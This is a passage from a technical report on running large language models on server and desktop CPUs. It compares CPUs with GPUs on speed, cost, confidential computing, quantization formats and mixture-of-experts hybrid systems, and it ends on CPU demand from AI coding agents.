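| Llama 2 7B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| OPT-13B | 2.9 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| OPT-30B | 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 11.1 |
| OPT-66B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

On models that fit in its memory, the H100 was 1.4 to 4.3 times as fast as the Xeon for one user and 4.8 to 11.1 times as fast for sixteen. Both ranges are roughly what the hardware limits would predict, since the H100 had 3 times the Xeon's memory bandwidth and 7 times its peak arithmetic speed.

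The H100's true lead on these smaller models is probably larger than Na and colleagues measured, because they ran the GPUs with FlexGen, which is designed for models too big for GPU memory, and the CPUs with Intel's own tuned software. For a single user, Llama 2 7B ran no faster on the H100 than on the A100, although the H100 has 35% more memory bandwidth, which suggests that software was limiting both GPUs.

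### When the weights do not fit on the GPU

The figures below 1 in the table all come from models too big for the GPU's memory. OPT-66B needs 132 GB at 16 bits, and the H100 has 80 GB. FlexGen kept the weights in the server's main memory and sent them piece by piece to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between a CPU and its expansion cards. The Xeon generated tokens five times as fast as the H100 on OPT-66B. It was 12.7 times as fast as the A100 on OPT-30B, which fits in the H100's memory.

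A short calculation reproduces the factor of five. Na and colleagues list the H100's PCIe connection at 128 GB per second, which counts both directions, so weights can move to the GPU at 64 GB per second. If all 132 GB cross the connection for every token, each token takes about 2.1 seconds. The Xeon can keep 64 GB of the weights in HBM and read the other 68 GB from DDR5. At the measured bandwidths, reading the weights takes about 0.4 seconds per token, 0.1 from HBM and 0.3 from DDR5. The GPU's arithmetic speed hardly matters, because the H100 spent up to 92% of its time waiting for data.

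Batching weakens the CPU's advantage, since one transfer of the weights to the GPU can serve every user in the batch. With sixteen users, the Xeon was only about 1.7 times as fast as the H100 on OPT-66B and twice as fast on Llama 2 70B. Once the prompts reached 256 tokens, the H100 overtook the Xeon on Llama 2 70B even though it still had to fetch the weights. The A100, whose PCIe connection is half as fast as the H100's, stayed behind the Xeon at every prompt length tested.

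A company with a second H100 could hold all of Llama 2 70B in GPU memory and avoid the problem. The CPU outperforms the GPU here because it has more memory, and only when the operator has too few GPUs to hold the model. A faster connection between the CPU and GPU also reduces the penalty. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and an H100, links them at 900 GB per second, but Na and colleagues put its price at about four times that of the Xeon with its memory.

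### Inference in a secure enclave

A hospital or bank that rents a server may not want the cloud company to read its records, or the weights of its custom model, from the machine's memory. Modern processors can run programs in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the program's memory and blocks access even by the machine's administrators. *Confidential LLM Inference* measures how much this protection slows inference. An alternative, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, can take up to 10,000 times as long, which is too slow to be practical for a language model.

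Researchers at ETH Zurich ran Llama 2 on Intel's Emerald Rapids chips, the generation after Sapphire Rapids. They tested two types of Intel enclave: SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. For the 7-billion-parameter model on one processor, SGX reduced performance by 5 to 6% and TDX by 6 to 11%. Five other models of similar size had overheads of 3 to 13%. Up to half of TDX's overhead came from running in a virtual machine, which most cloud customers do anyway.

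Every configuration on one processor still produced tokens faster than people read. Performance was much worse when a model needed both processors, because the chips must encrypt all data that passes between them and Intel's enclave software often put data in the wrong processor's memory. On two processors, TDX added 12 to 24% overhead, and some SGX runs took more than three times as long. Llama 2 70B was too large for one processor's memory, and even on two it was slower than the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token.

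An H100 in its own confidential mode lost only 4 to 8% of its performance, but it does not encrypt its HBM or its direct links to other GPUs. The CPU has more overhead but gives stricter protection. NVIDIA's later B100 encrypts both the memory and the links, and the researchers expect this encryption to slow it somewhat.

In these tests, AMX barely helped a single user and made a clear difference only with large batches, but the choice of software mattered even for one user. Intel's extension to PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, makes full use of AMX. Compared with this extension, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, took about 50% longer on the same job, and Hugging Face's standard library took twice as long. Someone who installs the usual tools on a Xeon may therefore get only half the speed that these studies report. Intel supplied hardware for the ETH work, but the researchers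 published their code and settings, so others can repeat the tests.

### Server CPUs in MLPerf

Most published figures for CPU inference come from companies that sell CPUs or servers, and these companies choose favourable comparisons. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Intel Claims Sapphire Rapids up to 7X Faster Than AMD EPYC Genoa* reports that Intel's AI tests compared a 32-core Xeon using AMX, which cost $5,945, with a 32-core AMD chip that cost $3,420 and has no matrix unit.

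MLPerf Inference is harder to bias because its models, accuracy targets and time limits are fixed. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs this set of standard tests twice a year. The results offer little comparison between competing CPUs, though. Intel says it was the only company to enter stand-alone server CPUs in the rounds of April 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that an Intel Xeon was again the only stand-alone CPU in September 2026.

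The most detailed CPU results come from Lenovo, which sells the server it tested. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo ThinkSystem SR650 V4 with Intel Xeon 6* (2025) covers a machine with two Xeon 6787P processors, 86 cores each, and a terabyte of DDR5 memory. In the language-model test, Llama 3.1 8B summarizes news articles of about 870 tokens in at most 128 tokens. In the "offline" version, the system receives all the articles at once. In the "server" version, requests arrive over time, and the system has to start each answer within 2 seconds and then produce at least 10 tokens per second for each user. The next table compares Lenovo's results with the best per-GPU results that NVIDIA reported for the same tests in September 2025.

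| Test | Lenovo server, two CPUs | NVIDIA, one GPU | GPU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, server | 276 tokens/s | 16,099 tokens/s | 58 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, offline | 777 tokens/s | 18,370 tokens/s | 24 times |
| R-GAT (classifying items in a network), offline | 13,600 samples/s | 81,404 samples/s | 6 times |
| RetinaNet (finding objects in images), server | 375 images/s | 1,801 images/s | 5 times |
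| DLRMv2 (recommendation), server | 11,800 queries/s | 46,259 queries/s | 4 times |

The GPU records may come from different NVIDIA GPUs, and NVIDIA picked its best result for each test, but the contrast between the first two rows and the last is too large for selection to explain. Recommendation models spend much of their time on table lookups, while summarizing long articles is almost all arithmetic. NVIDIA also benefited from using 4-bit weights.

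Counting operations confirms that arithmetic limits the CPUs' speed in the offline test. If every summary is 128 tokens long, 777 tokens per second is about six articles per second. Each article takes about 1,000 tokens, including the prompt, and each token requires 16 billion operations. The two processors together therefore perform about 97 trillion operations per second, or 48 trillion each, which is close to the 40 trillion that Lin and colleagues cite for chips of this generation.

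The CPUs lose almost two-thirds of their throughput when they have to meet the server test's time limits, while the GPU loses an eighth. Reading one article takes 14 trillion operations, or about 0.3 seconds on one of the Xeons at that speed. Other users' answers may have to wait while this happens. The Xeons cannot take on more work without breaking the limits. Google's 2017 comparison of its first TPU with a CPU found the same weakness in the CPU.

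Lenovo calculates from these results that one server can handle 33 to 43 conversations at once, depending on the length of the answers. That would be enough for an internal assistant in a medium-sized company. Lenovo also advertises second place in the server test and third place in the offline test. Since a single GPU was 24 to 58 times as fast, those rankings can only refer to CPU servers, and Intel was the only CPU maker in the competition.

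Seven months later, the same type of server had hardly improved. Lenovo Press' *SR650 V4 Scalable Enterprise AI Performance in MLPerf 6.0* (2026) reports 282 tokens per second in the server test and 776 offline. By contrast, software alone raised NVIDIA's performance by up to 1.6 times between the two rounds of 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu, and its new Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the previous generation. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes Intel as aiming at workstations and small local systems instead of competing with NVIDIA and AMD in data centres. Most Xeons in MLPerf serve as hosts for other chips, as they did in more than half of the entries in April 2026.

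### What a million tokens costs

The cost of a million tokens is the machine's hourly price multiplied by the hours it takes to produce them. Cloud prices vary between providers and from month to month, but a GPU's speed relative to a CPU determines how much more it can cost per hour and still be cheaper per token. The costs below are per dollar of hourly rent for the example model of 8 billion parameters at 8 bits, calculated from the theoretical limits of a Xeon 6900P with standard memory and an H100.

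| Use | Xeon | H100 | GPU is cheaper if its rent is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | $3.61 per million tokens | $0.66 | 5.5 times the CPU's |
| Large batches, short prompts | $0.11 per million tokens | $0.011 | 10 times the CPU's |

The GPU is cheaper at any batch size if its rent is less than 5.5 times the CPU's, and the CPU is cheaper at any batch size if the GPU's rent is more than 10 times its own. Between those ratios, which one is cheaper depends on the number of users. If the GPU's rent is eight times the CPU's, the two would cost the same at about 48 users, where the Xeon has reached its arithmetic limit but the H100 has not.

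In practice, a GPU serving one user can fall far short of its bandwidth ceiling. Chen measured an H100 at 30% of its ceiling with 16-bit weights, or about 63 tokens per second. The Xeon's ceiling at 16 bits is 38 tokens per second. If a CPU came close to that, the GPU would be cheaper per token only if it rented for less than 1.6 times as much.

*Confidential LLM Inference* compared the cost per token of running Llama 2 7B on a Xeon and an H100, using measured speeds and Google Cloud's spot prices (discounted rates for spare capacity). Both ran the model in enclaves, with 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens. For a single user, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the Xeon. The gap narrowed as the batch size grew and disappeared at 128.

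Longer prompts help the GPU, as larger batches do. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% cost advantage for the CPU into a 10% disadvantage. The crossover at 128 users therefore applies to short questions and answers. A service that summarizes documents would reach it with far fewer users.

Part of the CPU's advantage in that study came from how cloud companies rent out hardware. A customer can rent a few cores of a Xeon but has to rent a whole H100 to use it in confidential mode. Adding Xeon cores improved throughput up to 32 cores. The researchers suggest that an older Sapphire Rapids machine might be even better value, since it is almost half the price and up to 40% slower.

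The MLPerf results strongly favour GPUs for busy services. The CPUs would be cheaper only if one GPU cost more than 24 times as much per hour as Lenovo's whole server in the offline test, or more than 58 times as much in the server test. Hardware prices differ by much less. Na and colleagues put the list price of an H100 at three times that of the Xeon Max, and the ETH researchers give prices of about $30,000 for an H100 and $10,710 for their larger Xeon. Neither comparison includes the rest of the server.

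These calculations assume that the machine is busy for every hour someone pays for. A small firm that needs 1,000 answers a day, at 500 tokens each, would keep the Xeon busy for 1.8 hours at its theoretical limit and the H100 for 20 minutes. If the firm rents either machine around the clock, the one with the lower hourly price is cheaper, even if it is slower. If the firm already has a server with time to spare, running the model adds little cost beyond electricity.

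Intel (2026) gives similar advice in a sales presentation. It recommends Xeons for small language models and for "guardrail" models, which check the inputs or outputs of a larger model, and calls the GPU the "workhorse" for planning and reasoning. This concession is believable because Intel has a commercial incentive to claim more for its CPUs.

More bandwidth could make CPUs competitive for larger models or more users. Hardwareluxx's *Intel nennt neue Details zu Diamond Rapids und der GPU D270* (2026) reports that Intel's next server chips, Diamond Rapids, should have up to 256 cores, an improved version of AMX, and the same 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth as AMD's Venice. That bandwidth would reduce the H100's lead for one user from 5.5 times to about 2 times, although newer GPUs are much faster than the H100. Intel has not announced how much arithmetic the chips can do or how much power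 they will use. Some CPU servers already have far more bandwidth. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* lists up to 7 TB per second for Microsoft's Azure HBv5 machines, about twice the H100's figure.

### Naver and Alibaba

Two large Asian cloud companies turned to Xeons for inference when GPUs were scarce. Fan and Ke reported in *Naver, Intel team up to replace Nvidia GPUs with CPUs* that South Korea's Naver was working with Intel on alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. By August 2024, according to CSET, Naver was replacing NVIDIA GPUs with Xeons as the main hardware for certain AI applications. Alibaba Cloud was advertising Emerald Rapids, the Xeon generation used in the ETH tests, as a viable alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models. CSET knew of few cases of companies using such CPUs to train new models.

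Neither example shows that CPUs can replace GPUs in general. Naver made the change only for some applications, and Alibaba's statement was an advertisement. It is also unclear how much work either company moved to Xeons, or for how long. Omdia's *China Hyperscalers Commercialize AI Amid Export Restrictions but Modern GPUs Remain Limited* (2025) still included AI-optimized CPUs in its comparison of hardware at Asian cloud companies, including Naver and Alibaba. It also found that NVIDIA's H800 and H20 were hard to find in Chinese cloud services, even though Chinese companies had stockpiled them. A Xeon can be worth renting for a customer who cannot get a GPU, even if it is not cheaper per token.

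## Open-weight models on machines with little GPU memory

Many people want to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a machine they already own. Its GPU may have 6 or 16 GB of memory, too little for most capable models, while its ordinary memory may be several times larger. Ordinary memory is also cheaper. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary DDR5 memory at about $3 per gigabyte and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about $30. On such a machine, the first concern is whether the weights fit in memory, and the second is speed.

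### llama.cpp and 4-bit weights

When Meta released its first LLaMA models in early 2023, its software required an NVIDIA GPU. That March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs such models on ordinary computers. Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that the main goal in the original notes was to run the model with 4-bit weights on a MacBook. Gerganov had written the program in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". It worked, and Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. In February 2026 Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used library of language-model code.

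At 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, which leaves little or no room for anything else on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits it takes about 4 GB. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, and a model's weights vary much more finely than that.

llama.cpp deals with this by quantizing weights in small blocks, as Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, explains. Its simplest 4-bit format, Q4_0, puts 32 weights in a block and replaces each with a whole number from −8 to 7. The block also has a scale, one 16-bit number that turns the whole numbers back into approximate weights. Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.64. The scale is then 0.08, because −8 × 0.08 = −0.64, and the other weights go to the nearest multiple of 0.08:

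| Original weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored number | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.64 | −8 | −8 | −0.64 |
| −0.30 | −3.75 | −4 | −0.32 |
| 0.19 | 2.375 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 0.03 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The 32 whole numbers take 16 bytes and the scale takes 2, so the block shrinks from 64 bytes to 18, or 4.5 bits per weight. One unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for the other 31 weights in its block but doesn't affect the rest of the model. If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single outlier could wipe out the differences between millions of small weights.

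Newer formats get more precision out of the same space. Modular's documentation page *block_Q4_K* gives the layout of a block in the Q4_K format. Each block holds 256 weights as 4-bit numbers in 128 bytes, plus 12 bytes of scales and minimums and two 16-bit factors. The 12 bytes hold sixteen 6-bit numbers, so each group of 32 weights gets its own scale and minimum. The minimum helps when the weights in a group are not centred on zero. The block takes 144 bytes in total, which is again 4.5 bits per weight.

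Kurt measured what the rounding costs by converting one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, into thirteen formats and giving each version the same five tests, covering mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and truthfulness. Some of the results:

| Format | Size | Average of five tests | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
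| Q5_0 (5-bit) | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Q4_0 (4-bit) | 4.7 GB | 68.0 | 75.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The 5-bit version probably beat the original by chance. The loss is small down to 4 bits, at least with a good format, and then grows quickly. Going from Q4_K_M to the smallest 3-bit format saves 1.2 GB but lowers the score by nine points in mathematics, where one wrong step ruins the answer. This is broadly what theory predicts, because each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance of the rounding error. However, these are short tests of a small model and may not detect damage that appears only in long chains of reasoning.

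### A 27-billion-parameter model on a six-core desktop

Hospitals have a good reason to run models locally, since patient records then never leave the building. In *Capacity over TFLOPS*, Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026) tested whether a computer that a clinic might already own could run a fairly large model. They used llama.cpp to run a 4-bit version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as a stand-in for a medical model of the same size. The file takes 16.65 GB, or about 4.9 bits per weight, because the Q4_K_M format keeps some weights at 6 bits.

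| | Desktop | Mobile workstation |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | AMD Ryzen 5 5500GT, 6 cores | Intel Xeon E-2176M, 6 cores |
| Ordinary memory | 67 GB | 34 GB |
| GPU memory | 6 GB | 4 GB |
| Peak memory in use | 25.0 GB | 20.4 GB |
| Wait for first token | 18 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Decode speed | 2.36 tokens/s | 0.62 tokens/s |

The model fitted comfortably on both machines but ran too slowly for conversation. A 500-token answer takes three and a half minutes on the desktop and over 13 minutes on the mobile workstation. Yune and colleagues recommend the setup for work that can run overnight. The desktop could write about 400 patient summaries of 200 tokens each in twelve hours.

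Memory bandwidth explains the desktop's speed well. The study does not report the bandwidth, but the Ryzen chip supports two channels of DDR4 memory at 3,200 million transfers per second, for a peak of 51 GB per second. Dividing that by 16.65 GB gives a ceiling of 3.1 tokens per second, and the desktop reached 77% of it. More cores or a matrix unit would mainly have shortened the 18-second wait.

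Memory bandwidth does not explain the other machine's low speed. Its Xeon supports slightly slower memory, with a peak of 43 GB per second, which limits it to 2.6 tokens per second. It reached only 24% of that limit. Yune and colleagues attribute the difference between the machines to the Xeon's age and memory bandwidth. But the peak bandwidths differ by a fifth, while the desktop was nearly four times as fast on this model and eight times as fast on one with 2 billion parameters. Overheating, a missing second memory module or the software settings could each have slowed the Xeon machine.

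Settings can greatly affect speed. Kurt's speed tests ran on a server with two Xeon processors and 96 cores, yet the 4.9 GB version of Llama produced only 5.1 tokens per second. At that speed, the server read about 25 GB per second from memory, less than the 39 GB per second that the six-core desktop reached. Part of the reason may be that llama.cpp did not distinguish between memory attached to one processor and memory attached to the other.

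The study did not test the quality of the answers. Its 900 prompts came from invented records of 300 patients, and Yune and colleagues state that clinical quality was out of scope. They estimated power use from the chips' specifications instead of measuring it. They did not try the GPUs because they reasoned that the whole 16.65 GB file cannot fit in 6 GB of memory, but llama.cpp can put some of a model's layers on the GPU and leave the rest to the CPU. With 5 GB of the weights on the GPU, the desktop's CPU would have had to read under 12 GB per token, which would raise the speed to at most 3.4 tokens per second.

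The claim that consumer GPUs have at most 16 GB of memory is also out of date. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, more than this model needs. The reason to use the CPU here is that the clinic has already paid for it.

### Weights with three values

A machine limited by bandwidth would run even faster if each weight took fewer than 4 bits. Microsoft's BitNet models go almost as far as possible by allowing each weight only three values (−1, 0 and 1), which takes about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). Two billion such weights need about 0.4 GB, compared with 1.1 GB at 4.5 bits and 4 GB at 16. The arithmetic is also simpler, which suits a CPU without a matrix unit. Multiplying a number by 1 leaves it unchanged, by −1 flips its sign, and by 0 gives 0, so the chip mostly adds and subtracts. Microsoft has published bitnet.cpp, software that packs the weights tightly and does this arithmetic on ordinary CPUs.

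Rounding an existing model this coarsely would wreck it, as the drop at 3 bits suggests. BitNet models are instead trained with three-valued weights, so they learn to work within that limit. In Microsoft's tests, its 2-billion-parameter BitNet model of 2025 scored about as well on average as ordinary models of similar size, but worse than the best of them on general knowledge and harder mathematics.

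The larger drawback is the limited choice of models. Someone who wants the strongest open-weight model can download it and quantize it to 4 bits in minutes. A three-valued version exists only if a developer pays for a new training run, which still requires accelerators. On a machine with enough memory for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, a 2-billion-parameter BitNet model runs very fast but is much less capable than the larger model.

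### Large models that read few weights

Mixture-of-experts models suit large-memory machines better than models that use all their weights for every token, because they need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it per token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. At 4 bits, the whole model takes 336 GB, more than four times what an H100 can hold, but each token requires reading only 18.5 GB. The Xeon 6900P, with 614 GB per second of memory bandwidth, could therefore decode about 33 tokens per second in principle. If the model used all its weights for every token, the limit would be 1.8 tokens per second.

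The saving comes from how the layers work. In an ordinary model, each layer first runs attention, which relates the current token to earlier ones, and then passes the result through a large block of weights. In most layers, DeepSeek's design replaces that block with 256 smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores these experts for each token and selects eight. An additional shared expert processes every token. Each of these layers has its own experts and router, so the selection is made separately in each layer.

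Nobody knows in advance which experts the next token will need, so all of them have to be readily available. As with OPT-66B on the H100, copying weights from ordinary memory to the GPU for every token is slow. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a server whose connection to the GPU carries 32 GB per second. The eight experts chosen in each of the 58 layers that have experts total about 10 GB at 4 bits, so copying them would take about a third of a second per token. The server's two CPUs can read the same 10 GB from their own memory in 23 milliseconds, so running the experts on the CPUs is faster.

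### How KTransformers divides the work

KTransformers, developed at Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI, puts 17 billion of DeepSeek's parameters on the GPU and 654 billion on the CPUs. The GPU's share includes attention and the shared experts, which every token uses. At 4 bits per parameter, this share takes 8.5 GB, which fits on a 16 GB gaming card. For each layer, the GPU runs attention and the router, then sends the CPUs the token's intermediate results, a few thousand numbers, and the list of eight chosen experts. The CPUs run those experts while the GPU runs the shared one, and the program adds the results before starting the next layer.

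Earlier programs had used the same division, but on a server with two Xeons and an A100 they decoded DeepSeek-V3, which has the same size and structure as R1, at 4.68 tokens per second with 16-bit weights. Chen and colleagues found several causes:

- Fiddler, one of the earlier programs, launched over 7,000 small GPU programs per token, and the launches took up 73% of the GPU's time. KTransformers records the whole sequence once and replays it, which made decoding up to 1.23 times as fast.
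- Each Xeon reads its own memory at 220 GB per second and the other's at 125. KTransformers gives each processor half of every expert, so both read mostly from their own memory. This made decoding up to 1.63 times as fast.
- In prefill, Intel's standard library reached only 7% of the matrix unit's theoretical peak. After Chen and colleagues rearranged the weights to match AMX's tiles, their own routines reached 29%, or 21.3 trillion operations per second on one processor.

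KTransformers turns AMX off for most of the decode stage because a single token fills only one of an AMX tile's 16 rows. The older AVX-512 instructions were faster whenever an expert had four or fewer tokens to process. AMX is far better for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, which gives each expert 256 tokens on average.

KTransformers ran prefill 4.6 to 19.7 times as fast as the earlier programs and decode 1.25 to 4.1 times as fast. The largest decode gains were over Fiddler. It decoded 1.25 to 1.9 times as fast as llama.cpp, which Chen and colleagues had to modify so that it could split the model by experts. On the 16-bit DeepSeek-V3, KTransformers reached 5.87 tokens per second.

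Chen and colleagues also changed the model itself. The CPUs had been busy only 74% of the time and the GPU 28%, because each had to wait for the other's results. The change adds the results of some of the eight experts one layer later, so the CPUs can compute them while the GPU runs the next layer's attention. With three experts delayed, DeepSeek-V3 ran 33% faster, at about 7.8 tokens per second.

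The 4-bit version delays six of the eight experts. Delaying them lowered its average score on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, by 0.5%, while leaving them out altogether lowered it by 13.3%. With the delay, scores fell by 1.6% in both mathematics and reasoning, partly offset by small gains elsewhere. Users who need the model exactly as DeepSeek published it can switch the delay off.

### Later systems and the newest models

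LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes how engineers built these CPU routines into SGLang, a popular program for serving models. Other groups have improved on the fixed split between CPU and GPU. *HybriMoE* (2025) adjusts the split as demand for each expert changes, and reports 1.33 times the speed in prefill and 1.70 times in decode. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) presents Apex, which uses the number of tokens each expert has to process to work out whether it would be quicker to run the expert on the CPU or copy it to the GPU. On a home computer, other programs also compete for the processor. *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for ignoring this, and *Apto* (2026) is a system for PCs that do other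 work at the same time.

The strongest results for a very large model come from Wang and colleagues. Their server has two AMD processors, 1.15 TB of DDR5 with a combined peak bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second, and one or two RTX 5090 cards. DeepSeek-R1 ran on it at 21.5 tokens per second with the 8-bit weights that DeepSeek published, so users lose no quality to quantization. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, ran at 22.4 tokens per second. With 4-bit weights, R1 reached 28 tokens per second, compared with 22 for KTransformers on the same machine and 14 for a tuned version of llama.cpp.

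These speeds are good enough for conversation but well below the hardware's limits. At 4 bits, the simple ceiling is 33 tokens per second for a single processor with 614 GB per second of memory bandwidth, and this server has two of those processors and a GPU. Part of the shortfall comes from the CPUs' idle time. They spend only about 60% of the time per token computing the experts, and most of their memory bandwidth goes unused while the GPU does its part.

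Such systems had been slow to read long prompts. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers would need about 100 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt, because the CPUs do arithmetic too slowly. Their own system copies the experts to the GPU one layer at a time and runs all the prompt's tokens through each layer before moving on. Copying 654 GB at 64 GB per second takes about 10 seconds, which would be far too long for one token but is acceptable for 32,000. Their system reads the prompt in under 30 seconds. The CPUs still run the experts for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens.

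The hybrid design suits one person or a small office, because serving more people at once adds little throughput. Six users together got 1.6 times the throughput of one, so each received about 6 tokens per second. Batching helps less here because the model routes each user's token separately to eight experts. If the routing were random, six tokens would need about 44 different experts per layer, and the CPUs would read 5.5 times as many bytes to produce six times as many tokens. A cloud service with thousands of users avoids this problem because every expert has many tokens to process.

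Newer hardware may also remove the need for the CPU. *Beyond Capacity* (2026) proposes putting high-bandwidth flash, a dense and relatively fast kind of storage, beside the GPU to hold the experts. In its comparison, the best possible division of work between a Xeon and an H100 was 8 to 12 times slower than this design. The comparison favours the new design by leaving out availability, since anyone can buy a Xeon with a terabyte of memory today.

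The newest open models can exceed the memory of even a large server. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, so its demands are close to DeepSeek-R1's. Kimi K3 is far bigger. Its weights take up about 1.56 TB although they are already in a 4-bit format, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Wang and colleagues' server, as they configured it, has too little memory for Kimi K3, but larger memory modules would fix this. vLLM's developers recommend at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for the same model.

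### Memory prices

All this depends on ordinary memory being cheap, and it has become much more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for conventional memory chips rose by about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and kept rising in the second. The three main manufacturers had moved most of their production to HBM and server memory. New factories will not add much supply before 2027 or 2028, and the management of SK hynix, one of the three, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

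At $3 per gigabyte, the 1.15 TB of memory in Wang and colleagues' server costs about $3,500. If that price dates from before the surge, a 90% rise would bring the total to $6,600 and raise the cost of memory for Kimi K3 from $4,700 to $8,900. Small buyers may pay more than contract prices. The same 1.15 TB of HBM would still have cost about $35,000 at $30 per gigabyte, so ordinary memory keeps much of its price advantage. The rise also affects accelerators, since memory makes up 40 to 50% of the cost of their parts. It hurts people who have to buy a new machine, but not the clinic whose desktop already has 67 GB.

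There are better arguments for a private server than cost per token. At 21.5 tokens per second, a million tokens take about 13 hours. If the server draws one kilowatt, the electricity alone costs about a dollar at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Matsuoka cites a study in which the full cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending mainly on how busy the GPUs were. Matsuoka concludes that running models on one's own hardware pays off only with heavy use, or when privacy or independence justifies the expense.

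### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Local machines can only run models whose weights are public, so what people can do with them depends on how good those models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models as the number of days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

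Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure in a September report. It used data on the length of tasks AI models can complete and found a gap of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate puts them further behind than Raschka's does.

Both figures describe the best open models, which usually run in a data centre. The gap is wider for someone with a single machine. In Mozilla's comparison, the overall gap between open and closed models was about three points, but the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below.

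A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory is an exception to that pattern, because it can hold a model the size of Kimi K3 without a rack of accelerators. The model would be roughly three or four months behind the best and could handle only one conversation at a time, slowly, but oversight that works by tracking accelerators would not cover it. A laptop with 16 GB can only run a much smaller model, which lags the best by considerably more than 93 days.

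## AI agents and the server CPU shortage of 2026

A CPU can do two jobs for an AI model. It can run the model itself, as the Xeons and desktops in the earlier cases did. It can also support a model that runs on a GPU by preparing text, scheduling requests, moving data and carrying out the model's tool calls, such as searching the web or testing code. Companies and news reports often call both jobs "inference", since both happen while people use a trained model. In 2026 demand for server CPUs grew so fast that some buyers waited six months for them. Most of the new demand seems to come from support work for AI agents, so the shortage is not a sign that models are moving from GPUs to CPUs.

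### One agent task, chip by chip

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next command. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected records of 43 developers using two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. An average request took 8.8 calls to the model and 10.8 calls to tools. If a developer asks such an agent to repair a failing test, the work divides roughly like this:

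| Step | What happens | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent program adds the request to its instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far | CPU |
| 2 | The model's server splits the text into tokens, finds the saved KV cache and schedules the request | CPU |
| 3 | The model reads the new tokens (prefill) | GPU |
| 4 | The model writes a command that runs the test (decode) | GPU, while a CPU launches its programs |
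| 5 | The agent program checks the command against the user's permissions | CPU |
| 6 | A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, compiles the project and runs the test | CPU |
| 7 | The agent program adds the test's output to the conversation and returns to step 2, until the model gives a final answer | CPU |

The GPU works only briefly on each model call. At the median, a call had 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation in the cache, 875 new tokens to read and 214 to write. Because the GPU doesn't have to reprocess the cached tokens, small CPU jobs take up a larger share of the wait. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which splitting the text into tokens took up to 49% of the wait for the first new token.

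According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), agents commonly run their tools locally and call a model on a remote service, although some run the tools in the cloud too. A test that runs on a developer's laptop, for example, doesn't add to the demand for server CPUs.

### How the time divides

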